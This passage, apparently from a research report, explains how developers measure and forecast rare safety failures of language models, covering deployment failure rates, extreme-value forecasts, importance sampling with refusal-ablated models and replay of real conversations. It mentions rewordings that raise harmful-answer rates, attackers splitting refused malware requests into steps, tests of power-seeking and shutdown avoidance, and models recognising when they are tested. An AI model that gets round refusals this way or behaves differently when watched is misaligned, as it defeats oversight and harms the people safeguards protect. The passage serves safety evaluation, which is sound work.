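These counts don't measure severity. If one rare failure does as much harm as 500 common ones, the 40 rare failures do as much harm as the 20,000 common ones. Nobody knows the true ratio, so reporting the two counts separately makes more sense than merging them into one score.

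Real figures show a similar mismatch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One comes from "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had made models misbehave before. The other counts failures in ordinary ChatGPT use.

| Category | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
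|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

On the challenging prompts, the model failed two and a half times as often on graphic violence as on sexual content, but in use, sexual content produced eight times as many failures as graphic violence. Non-violent wrongdoing, which presumably includes fraud, produced no failures in the test but some in use.

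The in-use figures combine how often users raise a subject with how often the model then fails, so they don't show which category is better guarded. Sexual content may rank first only because so many people ask for it.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Even a test with the right mix of subjects contains far fewer requests than real use. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but a popular chatbot will produce it every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures from a small test in which none occurred.

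Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, its failure rate per answer. A prompt with a *p* of 0.1% looks safe if the tester samples one answer, but it is riskier than a prompt with a *p* of one in a billion. The forecast uses these differences:

1. Estimate *p* for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*.
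4. To forecast the riskiest of *n* prompts, find the score that only one prompt in *n* would exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The paper prints a minus sign before *b*, apparently by mistake.)
5. Convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of *S* is close to a straight line at high scores. They support this by analogy with how models improve with more training, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

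Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest has a *p* of 1% and the tenth riskiest 0.1%. On a line through those two points, −ln *p* falls by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The line predicts that the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a *p* of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose *p* exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets one answer. That chance can be high even if each prompt rarely fails. For example, it is 63% with 100,000 prompts that each fail one time in 100,000.

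For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing write 100,000 prompts about each. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast results for larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. They also generated 100,000 system prompts to test whether Claude, when given multiple-choice questions, would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

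The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: *p* of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
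| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but many of the true probabilities were minute, and the difference between one in a trillion and 50 in a trillion hardly matters. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights a better result, with forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The Gumbel method also underestimated the riskiest prompt only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

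Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But an answer that contains the keyword wouldn't necessarily help anyone make a weapon.

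Jones and colleagues say their simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of six orders of magnitude. They think the line would extend that far, but they haven't tested it.

### More prompts of the same kind

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments this was true by design, because both sets came from the same pool of 100,000 prompts about one substance. The experiments didn't test whether a forecast for one substance would hold for the other 18, or for fraud.

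The method can't extend to another category because *a* and *b* describe only the pool that supplied the prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 fraud prompts also has a *p* of 1%, but the tenth riskiest has 0.9% instead of 0.1%. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 fraud prompts is then about 1.2%, compared with 13% in the earlier example. Two categories can therefore have the same highest *p* in a small test and differ about tenfold at a larger scale. Anthropic's summary compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature near the surface and predicting how cold it is further down. Those measurements wouldn't predict the temperature of a different lake.

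*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes an experiment that fitted forecasts to the mildest of five families of prompts and then applied them to a deployment set with a different mix of families. For the original model, the forecast error rose in nine of ten runs. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

A developer could avoid choosing a category by drawing test prompts from all its real traffic. The forecast would then cover the whole mix of subjects, but the ten riskiest prompts might all be about sexual content. A line fitted to them would give no information about fraud, and a forecast for pathogens would still require a separate set of prompts about pathogens.

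### Rare answers to a single prompt

A tester estimating *p* for a rare failure may need tens of thousands of answers to see it even once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, from each of five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when 10,000 answers per request were randomly sampled. For Olmo-3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

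To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They make it by shifting the model's activations away from refusal, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. The unsafe version fails often, so a few hundred answers include plenty of failures. Each failure then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write the same answer:

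estimate of *p* = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version).

If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

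The estimates that needed less compute also showed how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it a jailbreak. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 7 million with the original wording and one in 700 with the worst rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 estimates probably overstates the risk somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a 10,000-fold difference.

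Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewrites to forecast the riskiest prompts in the other 70%, with good results. But they seem to have split the rewrites at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both groups. The forecast would then have covered new wordings of familiar requests rather than new requests.

Pernice and Aranguri's 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also starts from an unsafe version of a model, here Qwen 3 4B with its refusal direction removed. They blend the next-word predictions of the unsafe and original models in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. As the blend gets closer to the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line. They extend that line to estimate the compliance rate of the original model, which is too low to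 measure without many samples.

The test used HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to pick out the requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method can separate riskier requests from safer ones, but it doesn't show that its estimates of *p* are accurate. The test covered only one small model, and the paper warns that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

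*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at the same 2026 conference as the paper by Angell and colleagues, uses 8 million generated texts to study much rarer outputs, estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. According to Angell and colleagues, however, its experiments measured how readable a small story-writing model's texts were, not whether they were harmful.

All these methods estimate the chance of a rare output from a chosen model. Making the estimate for a pathogen prompt more precise doesn't make it more informative about fraud. The methods could still reduce the need to infer one category from another, because more efficient measurement makes it practical to test each category directly. But the methods for harmful requests need access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

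### Replaying real conversations

To estimate failures in use, a tester also needs to know what people ask. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with the users' identities removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the failures. Because the conversations are a random sample, each subject comes up about as often as it does in use, so nobody has to weight the subjects by hand.

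They checked the forecasts for several GPT-5 models against about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across nine categories of harmful content, a failure rate changed by at least half from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, while the challenging prompts predicted it in only 7.

The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 36.5 harassment failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 63.4. Across all 20 categories of harmful or dishonest behaviour, replay did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better than estimates from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but Williams and colleagues corrected that comparison after seeing the results and don't treat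 it as confirmation.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Changes in what users asked mattered less. If the software had copied the real service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The recent mix of requests therefore seems to be a decent guide to the near future, at least between similar models, though it may not remain one. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the topics and wording of text shift steadily over time, so old test data become less useful.

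Replay also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The conventional tests covered subjects such as coding, mathematics and deception, not ordinary misuse requests. Still, a model that detects a fraud benchmark may refuse more often on it than in use.

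The biggest gap for this report's main comparison is that none of the 20 categories specifically covers biological or chemical weapons. Adding one might not help much, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues recommend other tests for such risks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replay as a supplement to red-teaming.

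### What conversation logs leave out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's API. Someone planning a fraud has reason to choose a temporary chat or refuse to share data, so the sample may well understate deliberate misuse.

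Outside researchers have even less data. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally can't get recent conversations because these are private. The main public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes a version with just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

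Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That is surprisingly good for such old data, though this approach may work less well for other companies' models.

WildChat's users aren't typical either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate the collection and that nobody knows much about who they are. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, irregular spikes of activity in a later, larger version and used only conversations from before September 2024.

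Researchers may also remove the requests that matter for misuse. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* studies everyday problems with chatbots, so it excludes conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. An estimate of how often people try to jailbreak a model would be far too low if it were based on the remaining conversations.

### What developers' misuse reports show

Developers also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists the report's seven areas: cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams and fraud, and illicit distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). In a separate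 study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI has published similar cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, most of which used AI to speed up old methods. *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scripts, impersonate people, translate messages and keep victims talking.

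These reports are good evidence that fraud and biological misuse both happen, but they can't supply the weights for the earlier calculation. They include only the cases a developer found and chose to describe, and they don't give the total number of requests. If a developer searches harder for biological misuse than for harassment, its reports will make biological misuse look more common than it is.

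A ban also changes the data, because the banned person disappears from the logs, returns under a new account or moves to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some groups use different models at different stages of an operation. In one case from 2025, OpenAI found that an influence operation, probably Russian, had used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators, so OpenAI's logs would contain the prompts but not any videos made from them.

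Many harmful requests also look innocent. An influence operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for login code, edits to work reports and help putting data into spreadsheets. A grader that read those messages one at a time would probably count them as ordinary office work and record neither a harmful request nor a failure.

Some categories of misuse are easier to disguise than others. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone and found that they refused openly malicious tasks far more often than covert ones. Harassment tasks usually contained an obvious insult or threat, while fraud tasks could look like normal messages or purchases. Logs probably undercount fraud for the same reason, which would give it too little weight in the calculation.

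Even a correct count of requests about scams wouldn't measure attempted fraud. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. A potential victim and a scammer may paste in the same message, and only the rest of the conversation shows which one is asking.

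### Ordinary users and attackers

Reweighting works best for people who ask for what they want in their own words and give up if the model refuses. Their requests are roughly like random draws from everything users ask. Attackers choose prompts they expect to work and change the ones that fail. The same MIT Sloan article mentions Russian-speaking operators who, after ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware, asked for help with the code step by step.

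Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a fraud request. The model fails 0.1% of the time on 999 of them and 90% of the time on the other one. A user who picks a wording at random succeeds about 0.2% of the time, while an attacker who knows the weak wording succeeds 90% of the time. A tester who tries 100 random wordings has a nine in ten chance of missing the weak one.

Jones and colleagues forecast how well the most effective of many prompts will work, which is closer to an attacker's view than an average is. But all of those prompts came from one automated generator that didn't learn from refusals. They call this a "non-adaptive" adversary and say they haven't tested what happens when attackers adapt. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to develop might never appear among the generator's prompts, however many it produces. ARC, a research group that works on estimating very small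 probabilities, treats prompts chosen by an adversary as a change in the input distribution that can make rare events more common.

Attackers can also change the distribution of other users' requests. If someone posts a jailbreak online, thousands of people may copy it the next day, including people who could never have developed it. Both the failure rates and the mix of requests would then change, so conversations from the previous month would be a poor guide to either.

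The number of failures doesn't show how many people got help, either. In the example at the start of this section, the 100 rare requests might come from 100 curious teenagers or from one determined person. The 40 failures would be much more worrying in the second case, because that person could combine the answers.

The developer therefore needs separate estimates for ordinary users and attackers. For ordinary users, it can multiply each category's failure rate on realistic requests by how often people make such requests. For attackers, it has to estimate how many people want the harmful help, how many hours each would spend trying to get it, and whether the safeguards would hold for that long. Red-teaming can estimate whether the safeguards would hold, but misuse reports are a poor source for the number of attackers and their hours because the reports cover only people the developer caught.
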